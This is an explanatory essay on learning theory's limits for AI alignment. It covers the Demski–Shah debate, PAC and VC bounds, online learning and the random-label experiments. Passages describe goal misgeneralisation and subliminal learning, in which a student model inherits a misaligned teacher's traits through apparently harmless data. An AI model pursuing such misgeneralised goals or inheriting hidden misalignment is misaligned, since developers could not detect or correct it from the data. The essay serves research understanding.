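# Learning theory, assumptions about real-world data, and AI alignment

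## What the disagreement is about

Learning theory is the mathematical study of programs that learn from examples. Its central question is how well such a program will perform on new cases, given how it performed on the examples. The same question arises in practice in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Developers train a model, usually a neural network, by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until it gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Many functions would give the right outputs on those examples but different outputs on other inputs, and the safety of the system depends on which one training produces.

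The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the fact that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a troubling version of the problem, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that happened to produce good results in training. This can occur even when the designers specified the right goal.

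In the lecture *Machine Learning*, Tang (2026) describes a conventional program as correct if it behaves as desired on every input, which programmers achieve through proof and careful engineering. A learned program is instead produced by minimising errors on a data set, and nobody has specified what it should do on all the other inputs. Tang asks whether we can conclude anything about its behaviour on those inputs, and under what assumptions. Researchers disagree about which assumptions are worth making and how much theorems built on them would help alignment.

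### The vocabulary, with a spam filter

Suppose an office wants a spam filter. Its staff have labelled 10,000 old messages as spam or legitimate, and a program describes each message by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book and whether it presses the reader to pay. In these messages, all the spam came from strangers, contained a link and pressed the reader to pay. No legitimate message pressed for payment, and none both came from a stranger and contained a link. A rule that blocks strangers who send links therefore fits the labels perfectly, and so does a rule that blocks messages that press for payment. When a thief takes over a colleague's account and sends a fraudulent invoice, the rule about strangers and links lets it through.

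The *data distribution* D gives the probability of each pair of a message and its correct label. The error rate R(h) of a rule h is the probability that h mislabels a message drawn from D. Nobody can observe R(h) directly. The office sees only the training error, the share of its 10,000 messages that h gets wrong. *Generalisation* is performance on examples outside the training set.

Inferring the error rate from the training error requires an assumption. In the standard set-up, described in *Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning* (Nimavat, 2025), a learning algorithm receives m labelled examples that are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution D. The lecture *Generalization bounds* (2007) treats this as an assumption that can be enough by itself to support statements about the future. For example, suppose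 the office tests its finished filter on 1,000 fresh messages from D and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5 per cent. The office can therefore put the error rate below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation does not depend on what spam looks like, so it gives a *distribution-free guarantee*, one that holds whatever D is.

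It does depend on tomorrow's messages also coming from D. The invoice from the hijacked account is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The literature uses "generalisation" in two senses. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines it as good performance on new data "from a different distribution", whereas a classical generalisation theorem concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data. A reader who applies CeSIA's definition to a classical theorem will think the theorem is much stronger than it is.

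A learner chooses its rule from a *hypothesis class*, the set of functions (or, for an agent that acts, models of the world) available to it. The office might allow only points systems, in which each feature adds or subtracts points and the filter blocks a message whose total reaches a threshold. For a neural network of fixed design, the class contains every function that some setting of the parameters produces, and different settings may produce the same function.

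A learning problem is *realisable* if the true answer lies in the class. The problem at a different office is not realisable. Staff there count two kinds of mail as spam: payment requests from non-suppliers, which are fraud, and supplier mail without an invoice, which is advertising. Invoices from known suppliers and ordinary mail from everyone else are legitimate. A points system on the two features "asks for payment" and "comes from a supplier" cannot reproduce this. Each feature alone would have to bring the total up to the threshold, but messages with both features or neither would have to stay below it. If the four kinds of mail are equally common, the best points system mislabels a quarter of the mail.

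An *agnostic guarantee* covers such cases without assuming that any rule in the class is good. It has the form

R(chosen rule) ≤ R(best rule in the class) + ε,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers that shrink as the training set grows. For the second office this amounts to an error rate of at most 25 per cent plus a little. The theorem is true and the filter is useless. For agents the mismatch can be deeper, because the hypotheses then have to describe an environment. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopaedia, uses "nonrealizable" for the situation in which the true distribution need not lie in the agent's model class.

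Fitting the training data rarely settles which rule to use. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different descriptions of a message. If the first office's 10,000 messages all have different descriptions, 1,038,576 descriptions have no label, and 2 to the power 1,038,576 functions agree with every label the staff supplied. For any one unseen description, exactly half of those functions output "spam". The learner's prediction there comes from its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Whether a bias toward, say, rules with few conditions is a good one depends on how spam is related to the features. A *distributional assumption* is a claim that the data distribution has some property that makes the learner's bias lead to accurate predictions.

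The last term belongs to learners that go on learning while they work. After T messages, the filter's *regret* is the shortfall between what it earned and what a stated comparison strategy would have earned. With losses in place of earnings, and the best fixed rule in the class for comparison,

regret(T) = (total loss of the filter) − (total loss of the best rule in the class).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per message shrinks toward zero or below. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, from an online encyclopaedia of alignment, explains that a bound on such errors can mean only that the learner will not too often receive a worse payoff than it could have had "before it gets the picture". The bound allows any number of bad decisions as long as they do not lead to bad payoffs. A bound that allows fifty mistakes with bad payoffs also does not determine which fifty they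 are, though this is tolerable for a spam filter.

### The exchange between Demski and Shah

In July 2021 Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post about terminology called *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* Some alignment researchers describe the danger in terms of a *mesa-objective*, a goal that a trained system represents internally and optimises for, and Demski proposed to define "intent alignment" in terms of it. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team (Future of Life Institute, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*), preferred to ask how a system will behave on inputs unlike its training data, whether or not it contains anything that deserves to be called a goal.

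Either way, the difficulty is predicting behaviour elsewhere from limited observations. One commenter in the thread cited a proof that an experimenter who could put an agent into every possible environment could recover its reward function, except for its scale and zero point. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that acts optimally. A real experimenter sees the agent in only a few environments, and several objectives fit what it did there. If the agent later fails at one of these objectives, the reason may be only that it never had that objective.

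Shah gave a talk at a conference of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that argued for a focus on generalisation over objectives. According to Demski's paraphrase, which is the thread's only record of the remark, Shah also said in the talk that he did not expect formal learning theory to be relevant, although it is the mathematics of generalisation. Demski took this to be their biggest disagreement. He shared Shah's criticisms of classical learning theory, but replied that people in the alignment community had been developing tools that go beyond those limits. He was optimistic about one of them, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. He granted that it was a big question whether anything of the kind could compete with existing systems.

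The central complaint in this subject comes from Shah's answer. He wrote that existing theoretical work does not seem aimed at explaining why neural networks learn programs that generalise well, even when they have enough parameters to overfit and can fit a data set with random labels. In his view, explaining this seems to require making some assumption about the real world (the data set or the process that generated it), "which people seem loathe to do". He did not see the alignment community's tools, including infra-Bayesianism, resolving this complaint either.

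Demski defended infra-Bayesianism by saying that it does make an assumption about the world, namely that useful partial models of it exist. He also asked why the failure to explain neural networks should be the central complaint against learning theory. His own complaint was that earlier learning theory had not supplied what one needs "to slot into a working alignment argument", and he cared more about this than about a full account of why large networks succeed. He had first understood Shah to be arguing that learning theory makes bad assumptions about the world, that strong arguments for alignment need realistic ones, and that realistic assumptions are necessarily empirical and so not a matter for theory. He disagreed with that argument because he thought it plausible that theorists would find a guarantee that addresses some alignment concern and holds, under believable assumptions about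 the world, for some system they can describe.

Shah then narrowed the claim. He had meant it as his central complaint about theoretical work that tries to explain neural network generalisation, and had mostly been thinking of work outside the alignment community. He still argued that such explanations need an assumption about data, because the same network that generalises on real images of digits can also memorise those images with random labels, where it cannot generalise.

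By the end, Shah and Demski disagreed about little. Shah found Demski's argument about partial models convincing and the assumption reasonable. He was interested in such work and had listed it among the topics that might support claims about whether a system keeps to its objective in new situations. He still thought that it did not yet seem to be making much progress, but he now agreed that infra-Bayesianism was plausibly on a path where it could eventually help. Shah did not find compelling Demski's conjecture that large networks generalise because they behave like a mixture of many small models which training prunes, but both thought that this question had little bearing on which learning theory would be useful for alignment. Demski said he was "pretty resolved" about the conversation.

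The exchange is poor evidence of opposing camps of theorists and sceptics. Quoted alone, Shah's complaint reads like a verdict on learning theory as a whole, but he disowned that reading in the same conversation. His narrower claim, that an explanation of why neural networks generalise has to refer to the data, is harder to dismiss.

### What a theory might be for

Much of the disagreement arose because the two men wanted different things from a theory. A theory can serve at least three purposes here, and a result can serve one well while contributing nothing to the others.

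Theorists may want to **explain** why trained networks generalise. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, most deep learning theory a decade ago tried to do this by extending statistical learning theory to neural networks and deriving bounds that would account for their behaviour in practice. The essay attributes the end of optimism about this approach to the random-label experiments, but supports more research on a different kind of theory. Explanation also has new advocates in alignment research. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares present-day AI with the steam engine, which engineers could not make safe without a science, and presents a theory that relates training data to the structures inside a model.

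Shah's interest in explanation fits how he thinks about risk. In slides titled *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, he described the danger as "bad generalization": something changes in the world, perhaps a pandemic, and the AI system adapts with its general skills and continues to have a high impact, but no longer does what people want. He insisted that a solution has to come with an account of how developers will build the system, or it may not apply to real systems. By that standard, a theorem about a learner that nobody will build is of limited use. One of the remedies he listed was to choose data sets and architectures that lead to the desired generalisation, and developers probably could not do that reliably without some understanding of how data shape what a network learns. The explanation would have to be fine-grained, though, because knowing why the spam filter gets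 99 per cent of ordinary mail right would not be enough to tell whether it learned the stranger-and-link rule or the payment rule.

A second possible job is to **guarantee** how a particular system will behave, without necessarily explaining why. The office's test on 1,000 fresh messages, for example, bounds the filter's error rate but doesn't show how the filter works. According to Arbital, developers who train a system for a month and then release it in a fixed form can guarantee nothing about its behaviour in the real world unless they can justify strong assumptions about the training. Ordinary testing can also miss very rare failures, because they may never turn up in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to get around this by estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm itself, for example from a network's weights, and then optimising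 the model to lower that estimate. This requires no example of the catastrophe, but it does require a distribution of inputs over which to estimate, so the question of what inputs the system will receive in the real world remains.

A theory may instead **guide the design** of a new learner, which is closer to what Demski had in mind with his guarantee for "some system we can describe". A designer can build the learner to satisfy the theorem's conditions, which someone studying an existing network cannot do. But the result may be slower or weaker than the networks it would replace. Demski wrote that even if infra-Bayesianism turned out to explain the success of neural networks, it would not follow that it yields anything competitive with them. Shah replied that he would count the explanation as a success even if it did not lead to a competitive learner.

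An assumption about data also has to meet different requirements for each job. To explain the success of existing networks, it must hold for the data sets on which they succeeded and fail for the same images with random labels. To support a guarantee, it must hold wherever the system will run, including where someone is trying to break the system. To guide design, it must be true of the environments the learner will enter and simple enough for a computer of realistic size to exploit. A property of photographs might explain image recognition well but be no help in guaranteeing anything about an agent that handles a company's payments.

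### The opposite worry

The complaint may be that theorists assume too little about the world, but assuming something false is equally dangerous. The discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory* gives an example from physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun and the earth were about 20 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy, so he left out the most important sources of heat. Biologists already had evidence for an age of hundreds of millions of years or more, and more careful mathematics from the same premises would not have corrected his estimate.

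The office could make the same mistake with its filter. If it assumed that no criminal ever controls an account in the address book and that all fraud arrives with a link, it could validly deduce that the stranger-and-link rule stops all fraud. The deduction would still be valid after a thief guessed a colleague's password, but the first assumption would be false, and the rule could miss fraud sent from that account. The office could not have learned this from the 10,000 training messages, because both rules fit them perfectly.

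One common way to prepare for such changes is to name a set of possible environments, called a *perturbation set*, and train for good performance in the worst of them. A participant in Demski's thread doubted that any such set would contain the change that will matter in the real world. The participant argued that someone would at least have to show that the set is broad, and that anyone who could make the right statement about its breadth might understand the problem well enough to frame it quite differently. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to rescue learning theory with better assumptions, because most of the work would be finding and justifying those assumptions.

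An assumption can also fail by being circular. A theorem that assumes the data are of the kind on which neural networks generalise cannot explain why they generalise. A useful assumption must be checkable without first running the network and looking at the result.

The worry also applies to distribution-free guarantees. They assume nothing about the shape of D, but the usual ones still assume that next month's messages come from the same D as last month's. Spammers watch what gets through and rewrite their messages accordingly, so D can change.

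## Guarantees that hold for every data distribution

The office's test on 1,000 fresh messages gave a guarantee that holds whatever D is, and most theorems of this kind rest on the same idea. The examples come from the same distribution used to measure a rule's error rate, so a rule that errs often is likely to make mistakes on the examples too.

### Counting the possible rules

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", uses this idea to calculate how many examples a learner needs. Suppose that the hypothesis class H is finite, the problem is realisable, and the learner returns any rule that fits all m of its i.i.d. training examples. How large must m be to make it unlikely that the learner returns a rule with an error rate above ε?

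Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, start with a single bad rule. It labels each example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them fits everything is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, and so at most |H| e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

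m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a rule whose error rate is at most ε.

The term ln|H| accounts for choosing a rule after seeing the data. The office's test had only one filter to judge, so the term was zero. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares a learner with many candidate rules to someone who asks every archer for one trial shot and sends the archer with the best shot to a competition. The more poor archers take part, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky.

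For the first office, the bound is quite strong. Suppose its class contains every rule that blocks one combination of features. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the twenty features, so there are 3 to the power 20, or about 3.5 billion, rules. If one of them classifies every message from D correctly, then with 99 per cent confidence, every rule that fits 10,000 training messages has an error rate below 0.27 per cent on D. The bound applies to both the stranger-and-link rule and the payment rule. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the one that would have caught the invoice from the hijacked account, because that invoice did not come from D.

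The bound requires more examples as the rules get more complicated. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner should reach 95 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any rule in the class, the class has at most about 2 to the power 1,000 members, so ln|H| is at most about 693. Adding ln(100) (about 4.6) and dividing by 0.05 gives roughly 14,000 examples.

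A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class with up to 2 to the power 32 million members, and the same calculation gives 444 million examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, has 60,000 training examples. With that many, the formula guarantees only that the network's error rate is at most 370, or 37,000 per cent. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too weak to rule anything out. Almost all of the 444 million examples are needed because the class is so large. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds fewer than 200.

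A learner can also search an infinite class if the bound accounts for the length of the rule it finds. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a version of the bound for classes grouped by length ℓ, which replaces |H| with the number of rules of that length and adds ln((π²/6)ℓ²) to the numerator. For a 1,000-bit program, the added term raises the requirement from about 13,960 examples to about 14,240. Bounds that use a trained network's description length develop the same idea. The bound is still correct if only a very long program fits the data, but it is weak. Its usefulness therefore depends on an assumption about the world that the theorem does not make, namely that a short program fits the data.

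### What a class can fit

Counting the rules in a class can exaggerate how hard the class is to learn, since some infinite classes are easy to learn. The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is a better measure. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the inputs, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

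Rules that block every message above a certain length can label a single message either way, but no such rule blocks the shorter of two messages and lets the longer one through. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many possible cut-offs if length can take any value. The second office's points system on two features can produce every labelling of three kinds of mail but not every labelling of all four, so its VC dimension is 3.

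If H shatters a set of 2m messages and the learner sees only m of them, the training labels don't rule out any labelling of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to show that, for any learning algorithm given m examples, there is a distribution on which some rule in H makes no errors but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. Conversely, a class with a finite VC dimension d is learnable from a number of examples that grows roughly as d/ε. For yes-or-no classification, a class is therefore PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

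This settles the worst case, but it helps little with neural networks. If a network stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, its VC dimension is at most proportional to the number of weights, which is little improvement on counting the functions it can express. *VC Theory Overview*, a post for alignment readers, points out that the theory requires far more data than networks need in practice. The requirement also grows with every added parameter, whereas adding parameters typically improves real performance. The post nevertheless maintains that VC theory applies to networks. A large network can express some functions that it could learn only from an enormous data set, and a guarantee for every function and every distribution has to cover those too.

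So far the learner could count on H containing a perfect rule. The agnostic guarantee gives that up. The learner can no longer discard a rule at its first mistake and has to estimate every rule's error rate, accurately enough that the rule with the lowest training error is within ε of the best in the class. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of m, so for finite classes a sufficient number of examples is

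m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the 1,000-bit class this comes to about 559,000 examples, forty times as many as before, and they buy a weaker promise.

### Learning against an opponent

All these results require i.i.d. examples, an assumption that fails when spammers adapt to the filter. *Online learning* drops that assumption. In each round, the learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer and adjusts.

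If some rule in the class is always right, the learner can predict whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict, then discard every rule that was wrong after each round. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, regardless of the order in which the messages arrive or who chooses them. With the office's 3.5 billion rules, that is at most 31 mistakes over the filter's whole working life. This bound would hold even after the thief took over the colleague's account, provided one of the rules stayed right.

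When no rule is perfect, an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the answer can make the learner wrong every time. Either "always block" or "never block" would have been right in at least half of the rounds, so the learner's regret after T rounds is at least T/2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David attribute this result to Cover (1965). The learner can avoid it by randomising its predictions. The opponent may still know the algorithm and all its past choices, but must fix the next answer before the learner makes its next random draw.

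The *Hedge* algorithm does this with a list of N "experts", which can be any prediction methods. Each expert's loss in a round lies between 0 and 1.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Pick an expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Observe the loss of every expert, including those not followed.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, and go back to step 2.

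Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, credits Freund and Schapire with the exact bound. If η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret after T rounds is at most

√((T/2) ln N).

*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that a standard bound for Hedge holds for every sequence of bounded losses. The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from. It tracks the total weight W of all the experts, which starts at N. In each round, ln W changes by at most −η times Hedge's expected loss, plus η²/8. W includes the best expert's weight, so at the end it is at least e^(−ηL), where L is that expert's total loss. Together, these two bounds limit the regret, which is Hedge's total expected loss minus L, to (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes this limit as small as possible.

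With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a full loss cuts an expert's weight by about 7 per cent. An expert 100 losses behind the leader has about 1/1,700 of the leader's weight. The expected regret is at most 186 in total, or about 0.019 per round. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In Seldin's construction, every loss is a fair coin flip. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest expert does better by an amount that approaches √((T/2) ln N) as N and T grow.

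The third step is demanding because the learner has to find out how every expert would have done. A spam filter can do this once it knows a message's true label, but a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not see what the others would have achieved. Seldin's regret bound for EXP3, a version of Hedge that observes only the loss of the option it chose, is √(2NT ln N). With the same 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows an average regret of about 1.18, so it is vacuous, since no loss exceeds 1.

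### What the learner is promised

Giving up i.i.d. data also changes what a theorem can guarantee. PAC theorems bound the error rate under D, but an arbitrary sequence has no D and so no such rate. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, observe that without assumptions about the sequence, there is no obvious baseline for judging a forecaster. Regret bounds use the best member of a comparison class as the baseline, so their guarantee is relative. If the best of the 1,000 experts is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the bound allows Hedge to be wrong nearly 42 per cent of the time. If all the experts miss a particular kind of fraud, Hedge will miss it too.

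Regret is also usually measured against a single fixed expert. Suppose one expert is always right for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, another does the reverse, and the rest are wrong half the time throughout. Every expert is wrong in half of the rounds, so Hedge can be wrong just as often and have no regret, even though switching from the first expert to the second after round 5,000 would have avoided every mistake.

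The guarantee has a subtler limitation when the environment reacts to the learner. Regret compares Hedge with how an expert would have scored on the messages that actually arrived. If the office had followed that expert from the start, different messages would have gotten through, and the spammers might have written different ones in response. The bound still holds against such opponents, but it does not compare what happened with what would have happened under another policy. Anyone who wants to use online training as a safety measure for an agent has to account for this difference.

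Each of these theorems avoids assumptions about the shape of the data, but either needs other assumptions or gives a weaker guarantee. Realisable PAC learning guarantees a low error rate in absolute terms, but it needs both i.i.d. data and a class that contains the true rule. The agnostic version keeps the i.i.d. assumption and guarantees only an error rate close to that of the best available rule. Hedge needs neither assumption, but it guarantees only that its performance will be close to that of its best expert. For alignment, having only a relative guarantee is a serious weakness, because the designer usually wants to know that a system will not do something terrible, and a system can match the best of several bad options and still do so.

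### A theorem about teachers and students

One recent distribution-free result is useful for alignment even though it is relative. It concerns *distillation*, in which developers train one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student can pick up traits of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. In experiments with language models, for instance, a teacher that prefers cats produces lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers can come to share the preference.

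*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) restates the theorem with two main conditions. The student must start from the teacher's *initialisation*, the parameter values the teacher had before its training, or very close to it. The analysis also covers only a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the error.

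The core of the proof is short. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters since the shared starting point, and suppose that it is small. Choose any inputs, and let J be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on them respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

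s = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step on some task, the student's error on that task cannot rise either, under the same approximation. The inputs enter only through J, and the result holds for every J, so the inputs can be photographs, random noise or lists of numbers, and need not resemble those on which the trait shows up. A PAC theorem concerns new examples from the training distribution, but this result describes how training on one distribution affects behaviour on another.

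The inputs do determine how large the effect is. If the teacher's training left its outputs on the chosen inputs unchanged, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse how a training step on one input changes the student's predictions on another. They find that the effect vanishes when the two inputs depend on the shared part of the network in unrelated ways. In their account, random noise transfers more than structured images because it excites more of the network's internal features. The theorem establishes the direction of the first step without any claim about real data, but predicting how much a student will inherit requires looking at the data.

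Kitkana and Arora tested the effect with small networks on MNIST. Each network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify 50,000 digit images with the digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Across 100 random seeds, the students classified an average of 55.28 per cent of real test digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

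This experiment goes beyond the theorem because the students took many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof guarantees the direction of the first update but not that later updates stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora found that the gradient for matching the extra outputs also pointed towards better digit classification on about 78 per cent of steps, though the average alignment was very weak (a cosine of 0.0075). When they removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, but the students still matched the extra outputs about as well. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism drives the effect in these small networks. Removing the aligned part is less useful as a defence, because it requires knowing which trait to look for.

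The connection is less certain for language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The effect appeared when training changed the weights only through a small add-on and used an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each parameter separately. It did not appear with full finetuning or with plain gradient descent, which is the method the theorem describes. The theorem may still be right about the direction of the first step in those runs, but that step could be too small to produce the effect.

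Shuffling the numbers in the teacher's responses or paraphrasing its text also destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). This does not contradict the theorem, because a shuffled list is no longer the teacher's output.

A developer might use a misaligned model to generate training data, remove everything that looks harmful and train a copy of the same base model on the rest. Kitkana and Arora warn that this student could inherit the misalignment even if the data set contains no misaligned outputs. Showing that the data look harmless does little to answer this worry, because the theorem's conclusion does not depend on what the data contain. The theorem also applies to a good teacher, whose student is drawn towards it in the same way. The developer needs to know which base model each one started from and whether the teacher can be trusted.

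## Why explaining neural network generalisation requires an assumption about data

For a large neural network, the PAC and VC bounds above are true but vacuous. There are two arguments that no proof, however clever, can explain why networks generalise unless it assumes something about the data. The first is based on counting the ways to label a set of inputs, and the second on an experiment.

### Ten inputs, three of them seen

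Suppose that there are only ten possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and that a learner sees the labels of three. The other seven inputs can be labelled in 2 to the power 7, or 128, ways, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts for each of the seven, that prediction is wrong in exactly half of the 128 labellings, so the learner makes an average of 3.5 errors out of seven. A learner that extends the pattern in its three examples therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite or one that always outputs 0.

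This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes his interpretation that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Wolpert applied this even to cross-validation, the common practice of comparing learners on held-out examples and keeping the best one. In his view, this is no more justified than keeping the worst one.

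The argument is weak because its average gives every labelling the same weight. If all 128 labellings are equally likely, the unseen labels are independent coin flips and the three examples contain no information about them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an analysis by Rao and colleagues that describes this as a random universe in which learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all learners are equally good in such a universe, and Wolpert gave no convincing reason to think that we live in one.

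The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook does not need the equal weights. Suppose that the learner draws three examples independently and that all ten inputs are equally likely. At least seven inputs remain unseen, so the learner's error rate over all ten, averaged over the labellings, is at least 3.5/10, or 35 per cent. Its expected error rate must therefore be at least 35 per cent on some particular labelling. A second learner that always outputs this labelling would make no errors on it. The textbook's result about shattered sets, described above, uses the same reasoning.

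A neural network together with its training procedure is a learner in this sense, so there are labellings on which it fails. Any explanation of why it succeeds on photographs must mention something true of photographs and their labels but false of those labellings. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one vector describes the learner and the other describes which targets occur in the world, and the learner does well to the extent that the two line up.

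On its own, this is a rather weak argument about neural networks, because a network might be unable to fit the bad labellings. The second office's points system could not fit the labels, but this failure was harmless because the staff could see its high training error. If networks were similar, a low training error would itself be evidence of a low error rate, and we would not need an assumption about photographs.

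### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether networks are like this. They trained standard image classifiers once on correct labels and once with every label replaced by a class chosen at random, leaving the images, the network, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. Their data sets included CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The results below are from runs without explicit regularisation, which means techniques meant to discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights.

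| Data set and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | true | 100.00% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | random | 100.00% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | true | 100.00% | 76.07% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 100.00% | 52.39% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100.00% | 10.48% |
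| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet. The networks therefore memorised the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but learned nothing that carried over to new images. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks could fit random labels even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with pure noise.

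They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each. Their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, have d = 2,352. About 102,000 weights are therefore enough to memorise labels for all 50,000 images, and the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

### From the experiment to a proof

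Shah's remark that the same network can memorise digits with random labels relies on this result and can be made into a proof. The proof starts with any proposed bound B on the error rate that depends only on the architecture, the optimiser, the sample size and the training error, and holds with high probability for every data distribution.

1. Let D′ be the distribution that draws an image in the usual way and then picks one of the ten labels at random, without regard to the image. Examples from D′ are i.i.d., so B has to hold for D′.
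2. Every rule has an error rate of exactly 90 per cent on D′, because the label of a fresh image is independent of anything the rule can use.
3. The Inception network reaches zero training error on 50,000 randomly labelled images. B must therefore be at least 90 per cent for this network, this optimiser, 50,000 examples and zero training error. Otherwise it would be false for D′.
4. On the true labels, all four of these quantities are the same, so B is again at least 90 per cent. The network's actual test error was 14.25 per cent.

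The argument holds however B was derived. It also holds if B uses the images, because they are the same in both runs. The assumption therefore has to concern how labels relate to images. Photographs may well occupy only a tiny, orderly part of the space of possible pixel patterns, but this would be equally true under D′, so it cannot by itself explain low error.

The proof requires equal training errors, but on ImageNet they were 0.47 per cent with true labels and 4.80 per cent with random ones. A weaker version still works for the usual kind of bound, which is the training error plus a penalty that depends on the network and the sample size. For the bound to hold on random labels, this penalty must be at least 95.1 percentage points, so the bound for the true labels is at least 95.6 per cent. The actual error was 40.2 per cent. The argument fails altogether for a network that cannot fit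 random labels. With a penalty on large weights, AlexNet did not converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels, although Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them.

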